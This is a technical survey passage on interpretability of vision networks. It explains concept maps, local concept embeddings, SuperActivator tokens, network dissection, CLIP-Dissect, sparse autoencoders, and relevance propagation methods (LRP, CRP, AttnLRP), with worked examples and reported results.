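$$a = \sum_{\text{positions}} \hat{M} \odot \sum_i \hat{p}_i\, \widehat{\text{IG}}{}^k_i$$

The hats mark rescaled quantities. Rescaling sets negative concept weights to zero and the largest weight to 1, so an attribution counts most when its unit is typical of the concept and its position is bright on the map.

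In one of their photographs, the network labelled an ox a dalmatian. "Spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit, so the ox's markings probably caused the mistake. Other concepts could still account for half or more of the logit, because the calculation ignores evidence against the class and the shares of different concepts can overlap. For example, "car" and "wheel" may draw on the same units at the same positions.

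To test the shares against a known answer, De Santis and colleagues adapted the caption experiment that Kim and colleagues had used for TCAV. They trained five small networks on photographs of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the photographs carried a tag, a coloured square with the class's initial, in a random size and place. They then tested each network on 200 photographs per class with the wrong tag. A network that still classified them correctly had relied mainly on the object, and one that failed had relied mainly on the tag.

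The shares mostly matched the accuracy. As tags became more common in training, accuracy on wrongly tagged cucumbers fell quickly, and the shares of the cucumber and the "T" tag on those pictures changed to match. In the networks trained with tags, TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags, even where, judging by accuracy, one mattered much more than the other.

The zebras show that concept maps cannot highlight the absence of something, even when a network relies on it. In the network trained only on tagged pictures, the "Z" tag had a share of almost zero. That was correct, because this network labelled anything without a "C" or a "T" as a zebra, whether or not it had a "Z".

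De Santis and colleagues also ran an ablation test on full-sized networks. For 49 concept-class pairs, they gradually removed the concept's component from the last layer's activations and then restored it. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the average gain in the class logit during restoration was 4.23 for the concept with the largest share, 0.49 for the second and 0.02 for the third. The ranking held less well in InceptionV3, where the rank correlation was 0.75 instead of 1. This is direct evidence that the networks use the concepts, but it covers only the last layer, where little computation remains before the logit.

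### A separate vector for each image

Visual-TCAV gives each concept a single direction, as if a layer represented all cars alike. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, fit a separate vector, called a local concept embedding or LoCE, to each photograph. This requires a segmentation mask, which marks the concept's pixels. Fitting adjusts one weight per unit until the weighted sum of the feature maps, enlarged and squeezed to between 0 and 1, matches the mask as closely as possible. The fit also weights the pixels, so that a blank map doesn't score well when the concept covers little of the picture. If a car covers 5% of the picture, each car pixel has a weight of 0.95 and each background pixel 0.05.

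A close fit to one image's mask proves little, because a layer of ViT-B/16 (the Base transformer with 16-pixel patches) has 768 weights to fit only 196 positions, enough to reproduce almost any outline. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit, but comparing the vectors fitted to different photographs gives more useful evidence.

They did this for six networks, three convolutional and three transformer-based. Their main source was COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, from which they took 3,212 masks in 19 categories. In several networks, the vectors for "car" fell into separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. A single vector fitted to all the photographs would average such groups together.

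Vectors for different concepts can also overlap. In one encoder layer of DETR, a transformer-based object detector, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped, as did those for bicycles and motorcycles. The vectors for bears overlapped with those for capybaras, which none of the networks had seen in training. To measure overlap, Mikriukov and colleagues group the vectors into clusters and calculate each cluster's purity, the share of its vectors that belong to its most common concept. A cluster of 12 bicycle vectors and 8 motorcycle vectors has a purity of 0.6.

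Low purity suggests that the layer represents two concepts similarly, but it can have other causes. Some vehicles in the collection are labelled both "car" and "truck", so the two labels have nearly identical masks and vectors. The background also affects the result, since a vector fitted to a cat on a sofa captures what separates that cat from that sofa. This sensitivity to background makes the vectors useful for finding similar scenes, though the matches can be loose. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched with the vector of a person playing baseball, they also retrieved people skiing.

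### Why the maps are weaker in transformers

LoCE works on a transformer once the patch tokens are arranged back into their grid. However, attention moves information between tokens, so a token's position in the grid is a poor guide to which part of the image its information came from. De Santis and colleagues left transformers to future work for this reason. Elisha and colleagues also make maps only for convolutional networks, and call localisation in vision transformers an open challenge.

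For transformers, ConEx only computes a concept vector, which Elisha and colleagues build by averaging the layer-6 patch tokens that overlap an outlined region. These vectors matched their concepts less well than those from convolutional networks, with an average cosine similarity to new examples of 0.53 and 0.51 in two vision transformers, compared with 0.67 to 0.69 in three convolutional networks. Elisha and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of working with patches, although cosine similarities from different networks are only roughly comparable.

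Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, did make maps for a transformer, and reported a negative result. In their method, language-anchored decomposition, a language model lists 25 visual attributes for a class. CLIP then scores how well each attribute fits each part of an image, which the researchers mark with a small red circle. These scores form a matrix $S$, with one row per position and one column per attribute. The layer's activations form a matrix $A$, with one row per position and one column per unit. The method keeps $S$ fixed and looks for a non-negative matrix $W$ such that

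$$A \approx S W^{\top}$$

Each column of $W$ is then a named direction. For a new photograph, the method keeps $W$ fixed and solves for the scores that best reconstruct the activations. These scores are the concept maps. CLIP supplies the starting point, but the final maps depend on the network being studied.

Akash and colleagues removed the top concepts and measured how much the prediction worsened, so a high concept deletion score means that the concepts mattered. Across 500 ImageNet classes, the score was 0.902 for a 34-layer ResNet and 0.02 for ViT-B/16. The researchers point out that these scores are not comparable. In the ViT, they removed concepts only from the patch tokens, near the end of the network. They left intact the class token, which had already gathered information from the whole image and is all the classifier reads.

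The intact class token also makes the transformer's good results hard to interpret. The transformer scored 0.98 on concept insertion, but a prediction that barely changes when the concepts are removed can score high even before they are reinserted.

The maps themselves are better evidence of a problem. On ViT-B/16, the map for "large ears" covered an elephant's whole head and outline, and the map for "playful cubs" was active across the entire picture of a bear. Colours and textures were located more accurately, and the map for "yellow peel" was active on the banana. Some attributes would be hard to locate with any network. "Cold blooded", for example, has no visible location, and its map highlighted the rocks and water around a crocodile. Misplaced maps also occur in convolutional networks. In one trained on skin lesions, the concept maps mostly formed a ring around the lesion instead of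 covering the interior, where much of the diagnostic evidence is, and the deletion score was only 0.418.

Some patch tokens hardly represent their patch. De Santis and colleagues cite *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet and colleagues, 2024), which describes tokens with unusually large vectors, mostly over uninformative background, that the model uses for internal computation. These tokens can absorb much of the attention and appear as bright specks in maps. The paper proposes training the model with registers, extra tokens that belong to no patch and that the model can use for this computation instead, which makes the maps smoother.

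Large vectors distort a concept map because the product $v \cdot h$ grows with the length of $h$. Suppose the concept's direction $v$ has length 1. A background token with length 10 and a cosine similarity to $v$ of only 0.2 scores 2. A token over the object, with length 2 and a similarity of 0.8, scores 1.6, so the background token looks brighter on the map. Dividing by the length of $h$ would correct this, but information that had moved to a token from elsewhere in the image would still appear in the wrong place.

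### Reliable signals in the strongest tokens

In *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025) found that the tokens most strongly activated by a concept carry its most reliable signal, even though these artefacts give reason to distrust such tokens. They used images in which people had marked the region of each concept, and compared the activations of patch tokens inside those regions with activations from images without the concept. Their main results are for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which takes both images and text.

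Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the tokens inside a concept's region were informative, meaning that they had a higher activation than 98% of the tokens from images without the concept. But most images that contained the concept had at least one token above that level. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the maps for "animal" and "person" both highlighted the dog, but only the "animal" map had any extremely active tokens, which Goldberg and colleagues call SuperActivators.

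They turned this into a detector that reports a concept if an image's most active token passes a threshold, which they tuned on separate labelled images. The table compares it with averaging all tokens, reading only the class token, and asking the model whether the concept is present. It gives F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1 and combine the share of detections that are correct with the share of the concept's appearances that the detector finds.

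| Image collection | Most active token | Average of tokens | Class token | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

For most concepts, detection worked best when the threshold kept only the top 5–10% of activations from inside the concept's regions. A lower threshold included more of the concept but also more noise. For directions from sparse autoencoders, however, the choice of threshold made little difference. Goldberg and colleagues suggest this is because training a sparse autoencoder already favours a few strong activations.

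They explain the pattern with a model of an attention head that responds to a concept's direction and writes more of the same direction back. If $s_i$ is the concept's activation at token $i$, one layer changes it to

$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij} s_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{\gamma s_i s_j}}{\sum_m e^{\gamma s_i s_m}}$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the head writes, and $\gamma$ sets how selectively it attends. For example, if $\lambda = 1$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and there are ten tokens, eight with an activation of 0, one with 1 and one with 2, then one step changes these activations to 0.3, 1.57 and 2.97. The gap between the top two tokens grows by 39%, and the gap between the second token and the eight lowest grows by 27%.

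Goldberg and colleagues prove that such a head widens every gap, and that the gaps at the top grow faster as long as the activations, weighted by attention, are skewed towards high values. After enough layers, attention concentrates on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the strongest ones shrink. Real networks seem to stop before that point. Ablating such heads reduced the gap between the strongest tokens and the rest more than ablating random heads did. The theory does not explain why some tokens start out stronger.

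The strongest tokens could still lie outside the part of the image that shows the concept. A background token that encodes the presence of a dog elsewhere in the image would work just as well in the detector as a token on the dog. Goldberg and colleagues tested location by using nine attribution methods to find the parts of an image that make its tokens resemble a target vector, which was either the concept's general direction or the average of the image's own SuperActivators.

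On COCO, all nine methods produced maps that matched the marked regions at least as well with the image's own target as with the general direction. However, the general direction's F1 scores were low, at 0.35 to 0.49, and the comparison left out images without any SuperActivators. Insertion and deletion scores also improved, but each score measures similarity to its own target, so the two sets measure different things. Neither target is the model's output, so these tests cannot show whether the model uses the concept.

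## Which kinds of concept appear at which depth

With CAVs and concept maps, the analyst chooses a concept and looks for it in a layer. An analyst can also start from the layer, label each of its units or sparse features, and count the labels for colours, textures, parts and objects. Repeating this for every layer gives a depth profile of the network. The usual summary of such profiles is "simple early, complex late", with colours and edges in the first layers and whole objects in the last.

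### Labelling units by overlap

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of the earliest general procedures for labelling units. The procedure uses Broden, a collection of images in which people outlined objects, parts and materials. Each texture or scene label applies to a whole image, and every pixel also has one of eleven colour names.

For each unit, the procedure finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the images. It enlarges the unit's feature map to the size of the image and marks the pixels above that level. It then compares the marked area $M$ with the area $L$ that has a given label, using a score called intersection over union:

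$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The sums cover every image with at least one label of the same category, so for "wheel" they cover all images with labelled parts. Suppose there are only three:

| Image | Marked pixels | Wheel pixels | In both areas | In either area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 900 | 2,000 | 600 | 2,300 |
| Bicycle | 300 | 1,500 | 200 | 1,600 |
| Cat | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
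| Total | 1,400 | 3,500 | 800 | 4,100 |

The score is 800/4,100, or about 0.20. Bau and colleagues gave each unit its highest-scoring label and counted the unit as a detector if that score exceeded 0.04.

The cutoff is low because the marked area is small, but it makes detectors for common concepts harder to identify. If black covered a fifth of all pixels, a unit that responded only to black would score at most about 0.005/0.20 = 0.025 and would not count as a detector. Bau and colleagues found that other cutoffs left the ranking of networks unchanged, but a different cutoff could change the ratio of colour detectors to object detectors within a network.

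They applied the procedure to two versions of AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers. One version classified scenes and the other objects. In both, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appeared in the fifth. However, units in the fifth layer did not go through the same sequence during training, from detecting textures to detecting objects.

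Raters who looked at each unit's most active image regions agreed with its automatic label more often in later layers. Bau and colleagues tested only units for which raters had already accepted a label written by a person. In the first layer, raters accepted 37% of the automatic labels and, in a second round, 82% of the human ones. In the fifth layer, they accepted 71% and 91%. Broden had too few labels for what the early units detected, so the profile is less reliable for early layers.

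### Labels without outlines

Outlining concepts by hand is slow, and it limits the labels to those that someone has drawn. A later method, CLIP-Dissect, needs only a set of unlabelled images and a list of words. CLIP scores how well each word fits each image, and the method looks for a word that fits the images that activate a unit most. For a word $c$ and a unit whose top images form the set $B$, the score is

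$$\sum_D \log\big[1 + p(D \in B)\,(p(c \mid D) - 1)\big] - \lambda \log p(c)$$

Here $p(D \in B)$ is the degree to which image $D$ belongs to the top set, and $p(c \mid D)$ is how well the word fits that image. An image outside the set adds $\log 1 = 0$. The last term penalises words that fit almost any image. Suppose three images belong to the set and $\lambda = 1$. If "green" fits them with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, and has an overall probability of 0.01, it scores $\log(0.1/0.01) = 2.3$. If "outdoor" fits each of them with a probability of 0.6 but has an overall probability of 0.4, it scores only −0.6.

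*From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to four vision transformers and a ResNet-50. The transformers all have the 12-layer Base design but learned different tasks. One learned to classify labelled images, CLIP to match images with captions, and MAE to fill in hidden parts of images. DINOv2, a successor to DINO, learned from 142 million images without labels. The researchers used 113,305 images and a list of 20,000 common English words. They labelled the 768 MLP outputs in every layer and kept the units that scored above their layer's average, usually 310 to 330 per layer. Because the cutoff adapts to each layer, the number of units kept can't show whether some layers are easier to label than others.

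After this filtering, 1,450 different words remained. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted them into nine categories with the help of two chatbots and checked the result by hand.

| Category | Words | Share of labelled units in the transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | Largest category in the first layer, almost absent from the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | Highest in early and middle layers, lower at the end |
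| Objects and machines | 449 | Small at first, large in late layers |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | Small at first, large in late layers |
| Places and buildings | 270 | Mostly stable, with a peak in the middle of DINOv2 |
| Activities | 154 | Mostly stable, but about 25% in CLIP's late layers |
| Abstract words, names, unknown | 204 | Below 5% for each category in every layer |

The early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, and the late layers had roughly twice as many. Many units in the early layers shared a label, such as the 19 labelled "green" in the first layer of the supervised transformer.

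Pretraining changed the share of units for each kind of concept, but not the general order in which the kinds appeared across the layers. In MAE, almost half of the labelled units in the middle layers were for textures and materials. CLIP had many activity units, which may be because captions often describe what people are doing. Bau and colleagues had seen similar effects in AlexNet. A version trained to colour greyscale pictures had almost no colour detectors in its last convolutional layer, probably because it never received colour as input.

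Dorszewski and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the transformers, training them further on narrower tasks. The late layers then had fewer distinct labels. After training on eight types of blood cell, the models had larger shares of units for colours and textures and smaller shares for objects, activities and natural elements. After training on 200 bird species, the share for colours rose. The share for the category that includes birds grew strongly in CLIP's late layers but hardly changed in DINOv2 or the supervised model, so the average increase was small. DINOv2 nevertheless classified the birds best, with 87% accuracy against CLIP's 80%, so a large shift in labels does not indicate a better result.

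### A survey of 6,600 sparse features

In 2025, Kim and colleagues had people label sparse features instead of using CLIP to label them. They studied three vision transformers (the supervised transformer, CLIP and DINOv2) and later used the features to build a simplified substitute for each network, called the residual replacement model.

In the comparison with raw units described earlier, raters judged whether each display was interpretable, answering "yes" (1 point), "maybe" (0.5) or "no" (0), and briefly explained their answer. Each display included the images and the individual patches that most activated the unit or feature. The patches mattered in early layers, where a feature may be active on a single patch and the rest of the image is irrelevant.

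The researchers then annotated 200 features per layer themselves, 6,600 in all, and cross-checked each other's work. Their categories included lines, shapes, colours, textures, objects, backgrounds and positions. A "semantic" category covered consistent meanings that are hard to put into one word, and other categories covered features with several unrelated meanings or no identifiable meaning. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects and other semantic features became more common with depth. For example, one feature in the first layer of the supervised transformer responded to L-shaped corners, and one five layers later responded to the foreheads of many animals.

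Interpretability was lowest in the middle layers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to features that are abstract and take effort to recognise, such as the narrow space between two objects or the vanishing point of a scene. That is plausible, but the displays may also have contributed. Their class information was especially helpful for late features, and the patches made early features easier to read, but middle features may have benefited less from either. The low ratings mean that people struggled to name the features, and are not evidence that the middle layers are less orderly.

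### Clusters instead of labels

In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) collected patch-token vectors from four Base transformers (a supervised one, CLIP, DINO and MAE), compressed them to fewer dimensions, and treated each dense cluster as a concept. This method doesn't rely on units, directions or words to find concepts. To compare two layers, they measured to what extent pairs of vectors that belonged together at one layer also belonged together at the other.

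The layers of CLIP, DINO and MAE formed two blocks, with a break between layers 6 and 7. At the break, the clusters began to match ImageNet's categories better and to depend less on a token's position in the image. Clusters at layer 6 mostly contained structures, shapes and parts of objects. By layer 11, related clusters lay close together, and those for dogs formed a distinct region.

The supervised transformer changed most between layers 9 and 10, where its clusters came to match the categories much better. Yet at layer 11 its clusters were less organised by meaning than those of the other three models. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that pushing similar categories apart may help a classifier avoid confusing them. "Complex late" can therefore describe a layer that separates categories well or one that places related things together, and the supervised model did only the first.

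Several problems weaken the claim about the supervised model more than the claim about the break after layer 6, which appeared in three models. The clustering algorithm discarded many vectors as noise, particularly in early layers. The supervised model's late layers were hard to compress faithfully, and their clusters varied between runs. The comparison with ImageNet uses the label of the whole image, so a patch of grass next to a dog counts as "dog".

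### Convolutional networks and transformers

Convolutional networks represent colours in earlier layers and objects in later ones partly because each position in an early layer depends on only a few pixels. Transformers do not have this limit, but Dorszewski and colleagues found the same broad order in both. They suggest that complex concepts need several non-linear steps, however much of the image a layer can draw on.

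Some individual features also match between the two architectures. Convolutional networks have units that respond to curves at a particular angle, and Kim and colleagues used artificial images of curves to test whether transformer features do the same. In the second layer of the supervised transformer, each curve feature responded to a specific range of angles, and together the features covered all angles.

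The early layers of convolutional networks and transformers handle position differently. A convolutional filter can detect a corner almost anywhere in the image, but the transformer's corner feature was active only when the corner lay well within one patch, not when it was split across several. Transformers also have features that respond to a fixed row, column or patch whatever the image shows, because the model adds position information to each token at the start. These features became more diffuse in deeper layers.

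In the middle layers, ResNet-50 had a larger share of texture units than the transformers, which had more units for objects and natural elements. The architecture may not have caused this difference, because the transformer figures average four models, each of which differed from the ResNet in its training images, its task or both.

### Simple information in late layers

The pattern "simple early, complex late" does not imply that late layers lose simple information. Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, tested whether they do for orientation, the angle of lines and edges. They showed transformers artificial striped patterns at 36 angles and recorded the activations at nine relative depths, so that they could compare the midpoint of a 12-layer model with that of a 24-layer one.

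Their main score measures how strongly orientation organises a layer. It is the correlation, over all pairs of patterns, between the difference in angle and the distance between the two activation vectors. Angles repeat after 180°, so stripes at 0° and 170° are only 10° apart and should have similar vectors. In most of the large models, the score rose at first and fell in later layers, but the depths at which this happened depended on training. The score stayed high to a relative depth of about 0.6 in DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3. In AIMv2, which learned by predicting its input piece by piece, it collapsed by a depth of 0.1. In MAE, it was still rising at the last layer. Vielhaben and colleagues found MAE's late layers well organised by meaning, so a layer can evidently represent both orientation and meaning.

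Model size mattered less than training. Within most families, the curves for small and large models were almost identical at matched relative depths. AIMv2 was the exception, and it was also the only family whose larger models were wider but no deeper.

Mohan and colleagues also trained a linear readout to recover the angle from each layer. It explained more than 95% of the variation in angle at every layer of every model, including layers where the main score had fallen. Orientation could therefore still be decoded when it no longer accounted for most of the differences between vectors. It may be easier to decode from these patterns than from photographs, because the patterns contain only stripes. The result also doesn't show that the late layers use orientation.

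Natural images provide further evidence of simple concepts at the end of a network. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 entries on the output tokens of DINOv2 and measured which features mattered most to linear readouts for different tasks. The top 50 features for dividing images into regions were all active along the borders of objects. Features that mattered for estimating depth responded to shadows, converging lines and changes between fine and coarse texture. Three features encoded position and were active on almost every token. These findings rule out a final layer that represents only objects, but they don't show what share of the 32,000 features are simple, because Fel and colleagues selected features by task.

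### Dependence on the vocabulary

A profile can only contain categories that the labels allow. Dorszewski and colleagues had no category for lines, shapes or positions, all of which Kim and colleagues found in early layers, so a layer full of edge detectors would appear in their results as colours, textures or something else. The growth in the number of labels may partly reflect the English language. The labels included ten times as many words for objects as for colours, and 19 units called "green" could respond to different shades or to green in different surroundings.

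CLIP-Dissect also matches words to whole images, which suits late units better than early ones. If a unit responds to a small corner in each of its top images, the best-fitting word will describe something else that the images share, perhaps their overall colour. This could inflate the share of colour labels in the first layers.

The same unit can have reasonable labels from different categories. Human annotators labelled one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer a "windows" detector, but Bau and colleagues' procedure matched it to the texture "chequered". Relabelling many such units would change a layer's classification from textures to objects or parts, even though the network stayed the same.

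Labels based on where a feature is active can also mislead. Fel and colleagues found features that were active everywhere except on a particular object, but that switched off when the object was removed from the image. Someone who saw only the active patches would probably call such a feature "background", although it depends on the object. Kim and colleagues' survey had a separate "background" category, which may include such features.

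These problems affect the measured share of each kind of concept more than the overall trend across layers. Human annotation with a broad set of categories, automatic labeling with a word list, and clustering without labels all found more object-related concepts in later layers. The exact layer where the shift from textures to objects occurs is much less certain.

### Dependence on units and sparse features

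Labelling individual units makes sense only if they correspond to concepts. Bau and colleagues tested this in AlexNet's fifth layer by replacing its 256 units with combinations of them produced by a random rotation. The rotation loses no information, since the next step could reverse it and the network would compute the same output, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In that layer, individual units were much easier to name than arbitrary directions.

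The same experiment shows that the number of labelled units depends on how well concepts align with individual units, as well as on which concepts are present, so a layer could contain many object concepts and still have few object detectors. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, had a similar effect to the rotation. AlexNet's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, while its number of detectors fell considerably.

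There is less reason to expect concepts to align with single units in transformers. The 768 outputs that Dorszewski and colleagues labelled go straight into the residual stream, whose individual dimensions have no special role. Fel and colleagues found that the sparse features of DINOv2 were spread over many units instead of matching single ones. Labelling a transformer's units may therefore miss many of its concepts. The filtering step also removes more than half of the units in each layer before counting.

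Sparse features avoid the need for alignment but can split one concept into several. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) traces part of this problem to the standard autoencoder loss, which adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each patch. Shuffling the patches within every image would therefore leave the loss unchanged. Suppose that grass covers four neighbouring patches. One entry could be active on all four, or two entries could each be active on two. If both solutions reconstruct the patches equally well with the same number of active entries, the loss does not favour the single "grass" entry.

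In DINOv2, neighbouring patches had similar activations from the first layer to the last, and a patch's neighbours predicted its activations better than random patches from the same image did. Mencattini and colleagues therefore built an autoencoder with two groups of entries, one that estimates what a patch shares with its neighbours and one that describes what remains. Extra terms in the loss encourage neighbouring patches to have similar values in the first group and different values in the second.

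They compared the two designs on DINOv2, using images in which people had outlined each object and region. For each labelled class, they found the single entry that detected it best and divided its F1 score by that of a linear probe. This ratio averaged 57.5% for the standard autoencoder that keeps only the $k$ largest entries and 65.4% for the new design. A measure of whether patches in the same region have similar active entries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The new design's reconstructions were worse, mainly in fine detail.

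On artificial data with known concepts, the new design recovered them better in all 300 matched comparisons for this type of autoencoder. But the treatment of neighbouring patches probably does not fully explain the splitting, since even the improved entries performed much worse than the probes on DINOv2.

Kim and colleagues used the same standard type of autoencoder, so the percentages in their survey are of dictionary entries, which may not correspond one-to-one with concepts. If "grass" occupies five entries at one layer and one at another, the layer with five will have a larger share of object features even if both represent grass equally well. An entry that is active on only part of the grass might also be labelled "texture" or receive no label. Splitting alone probably did not produce the trend from colours to objects, because the trend also appears in the unit labels and the clusters,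 which were obtained without an autoencoder.

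## Passing attribution down from an output or a feature to the pixels

A label such as "wheel" or "texture" sums up what a unit or sparse feature responds to across many images. It doesn't show which pixels activated the unit in a particular photograph, or how much that activation added to the score for "bus". Attribution methods address both questions, usually by propagating top-down from an output or feature to the pixels.

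### Dividing a score layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which dates from 2015, is a popular method of this kind. Researchers who use it call the shares relevance. Suppose unit $j$ has already received relevance $R_j$ from the layers above. If $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the layer below and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the connection, unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$ to $j$ and receives a proportional share of its relevance:

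$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

If unit $j$ has relevance 10 and its two inputs contribute 3 and 1, the first input gets 10 × 3/4 = 7.5 and the second gets 2.5. If the first input also receives 2 from another unit, its relevance is 9.5. The total relevance stays the same from one layer to the next, except for what the layers' biases absorb. This is called the conservation rule. If the biases absorb nothing, a score of 10 for "bus" becomes pixel relevances that add up to 10.

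A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each input rather than how much each input contributed. If the contributions of 3 and 1 come from activations of 1.5 and 1 with weights of 2 and 1, the gradient is 2 for the first input and 1 for the second. If the first activation drops to zero, that input's relevance also drops to zero, but its gradient is still 2. For the saturated bus, whose score was the smaller of $a_y$ and 1, the gradient is zero. LRP still gives yellow the full score of 1, because it passes all relevance through a non-linear step that has only one input.

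In a linear network, an input's relevance equals the amount the output would lose without that input. In a deep network, it is only an estimate of that loss, and the estimate can be badly wrong when contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 split a relevance of 10 into 300 and −290, because each contribution is divided by their sum, 0.1. One common remedy adds a small constant, ε, to this denominator. Another, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Doubling the positive contribution in this example changes the shares to 19.4 and −9.4.

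### Following one unit at a time

An LRP map shows which pixels mattered for "dog", but a bright patch on the dog's face could reflect its fur, its eye or its snout. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, separated these contributions by restricting the backward pass. In their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), the analyst chooses a unit $c$ and sets the relevance of all other units in its layer to zero before continuing towards the pixels:

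$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, \delta_{jc}\, R_j$$

The factor $\delta_{jc}$ is 1 for the chosen unit and 0 for the others.

A single unrestricted pass cannot provide this separation because it adds up the relevance that reaches a pixel by different routes. Suppose a "fur" unit has relevance 6, an "eye" unit has relevance 4, and the picture has only two patches:

| Route | Left patch | Right patch | Total |
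|---|---|---|---|
| Through "fur" | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Through "eye" | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 7 | 3 | 10 |

The unrestricted pass gives only the bottom row and the right-hand column. Those totals would be the same if "fur" had sent 5 to the left patch and 1 to the right, and "eye" had sent 2 to each. So the analyst needs a separate pass for each unit, but the first pass shows which units have enough relevance to be worth following.

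In one of Achtibat and colleagues' photographs of a dog, "fur" had more total relevance than "eye". The eye looked more important in the ordinary map because its relevance fell on far fewer pixels.

The same procedure can link a unit to the units below it. The analyst restricts the pass to one unit, adds up the relevance that each lower unit receives over all image positions, keeps the highest-ranked units, and repeats the step from each of them. The result is an attribution graph for one photograph. Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a picture that VGG-16 (a 16-layer convolutional network) classified as a bee eater (a bird), starting from a unit they named "animal on branch". Its relevance came partly from units for horizontal wood, brown and knobby textures, colourful feathers, and threads. These are plausible components of a bird on a branch, but the proportional rule determines the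 width of each link. Only ablating the wood unit would show how far the activation of the "animal on branch" unit falls without it.

### Dependence on the chosen output

CRP normally starts from a class score, so a unit's map shows where its activation counted for or against that class. Achtibat and colleagues looked at four units in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons or keys and had partly similar activation maps. When they started from the "remote control" score on a picture of a remote control, two units for round buttons received mostly positive relevance and a unit for keyboard layouts received negative relevance. When they started from the "laptop" score on a picture of a laptop, the signs were almost the reverse. The fourth unit received little or no relevance in either case, but it mattered for "typewriter keyboard".

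A unit can be active on an object but have no relevance there, so zero relevance doesn't show that the layer fails to represent the object. The attribution graph also changes with the output being explained. The proportions in which a unit at a given image position passes relevance to its inputs stay fixed, but the output determines the weight and sign of each position. To explain the unit itself rather than its role in a decision, an analyst can start from the unit's activation instead of the class score.

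Because relevance depends on the output, it helps show what a network uses a unit for. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. The images that most activated the units relevant to the watermark suggested that these units detect white strokes, while the images in which the units were most relevant suggested that the network uses them to recognize written characters. Switching off the 20 most relevant of these units one after another changed the network's confidence in "safe", but the units were not decisive for the correct answer. One of them was also highly relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose training pictures often carried similar watermarks. The network used the same unit to detect whiskers on pumas and threads in spiderwebs, so deleting it to stop the network from relying on watermarks could damage legitimate classifications.

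Achtibat and colleagues also tested whether their explanations help people. They trained two networks, only one of which learned to rely on a black border around the image, and asked participants, 25 for each of five explanation methods, whether the border had influenced a prediction. With CRP maps and example images, participants detected the influence 89% of the time when it was present and ruled it out 73% of the time when it was absent. The next-best method, Grad-CAM, which makes coarse maps from a late layer, reached 75% and 53%. People who saw integrated gradients did little better than guessing (54% and 50%) but were the most confident. Participants rated CRP the least clear. They also knew which flaw to look for, which an analyst usually doesn't.

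### Attention and normalisation

The basic LRP formula assumes that the weights are fixed after training. In a transformer, the attention weights between tokens depend on the image, so credit for what a token receives could be split between the attention weight and the content it multiplies. An early adaptation, CP-LRP, avoids much of this problem by treating the attention weights as constants and sending all relevance through the content. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), CP-LRP's early implementations applied LRP's rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the MLP.

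Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, worked out rules for each step. When two activations multiply each other, each receives half of the relevance. The half that goes to the attention weight continues through the softmax, the function that turns raw matching scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$ that add up to 1:

$$R_i^{\text{score}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

For example, raw scores of 2 and 0 produce attention weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a constant term and never reaches the pixels. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss because the softmax spreads attention evenly even when every raw score is zero, so the input isn't responsible for all of the attention.

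Normalisation creates a different difficulty. Doubling every number in a token's vector leaves the normalised vector almost unchanged, so a linear approximation around the actual values assigns about 99% of the relevance to the constant term and almost none to the input. AttnLRP holds the divisor fixed, so relevance passes through the step unchanged.

To compare methods on ViT-B/16, Achtibat and colleagues removed parts of each image, once starting with the most relevant and once starting with the least relevant. The score is the area between the two curves, so higher is better.

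| Method | Score on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 |
| KernelSHAP (hides many combinations of image parts) | 4.71 |
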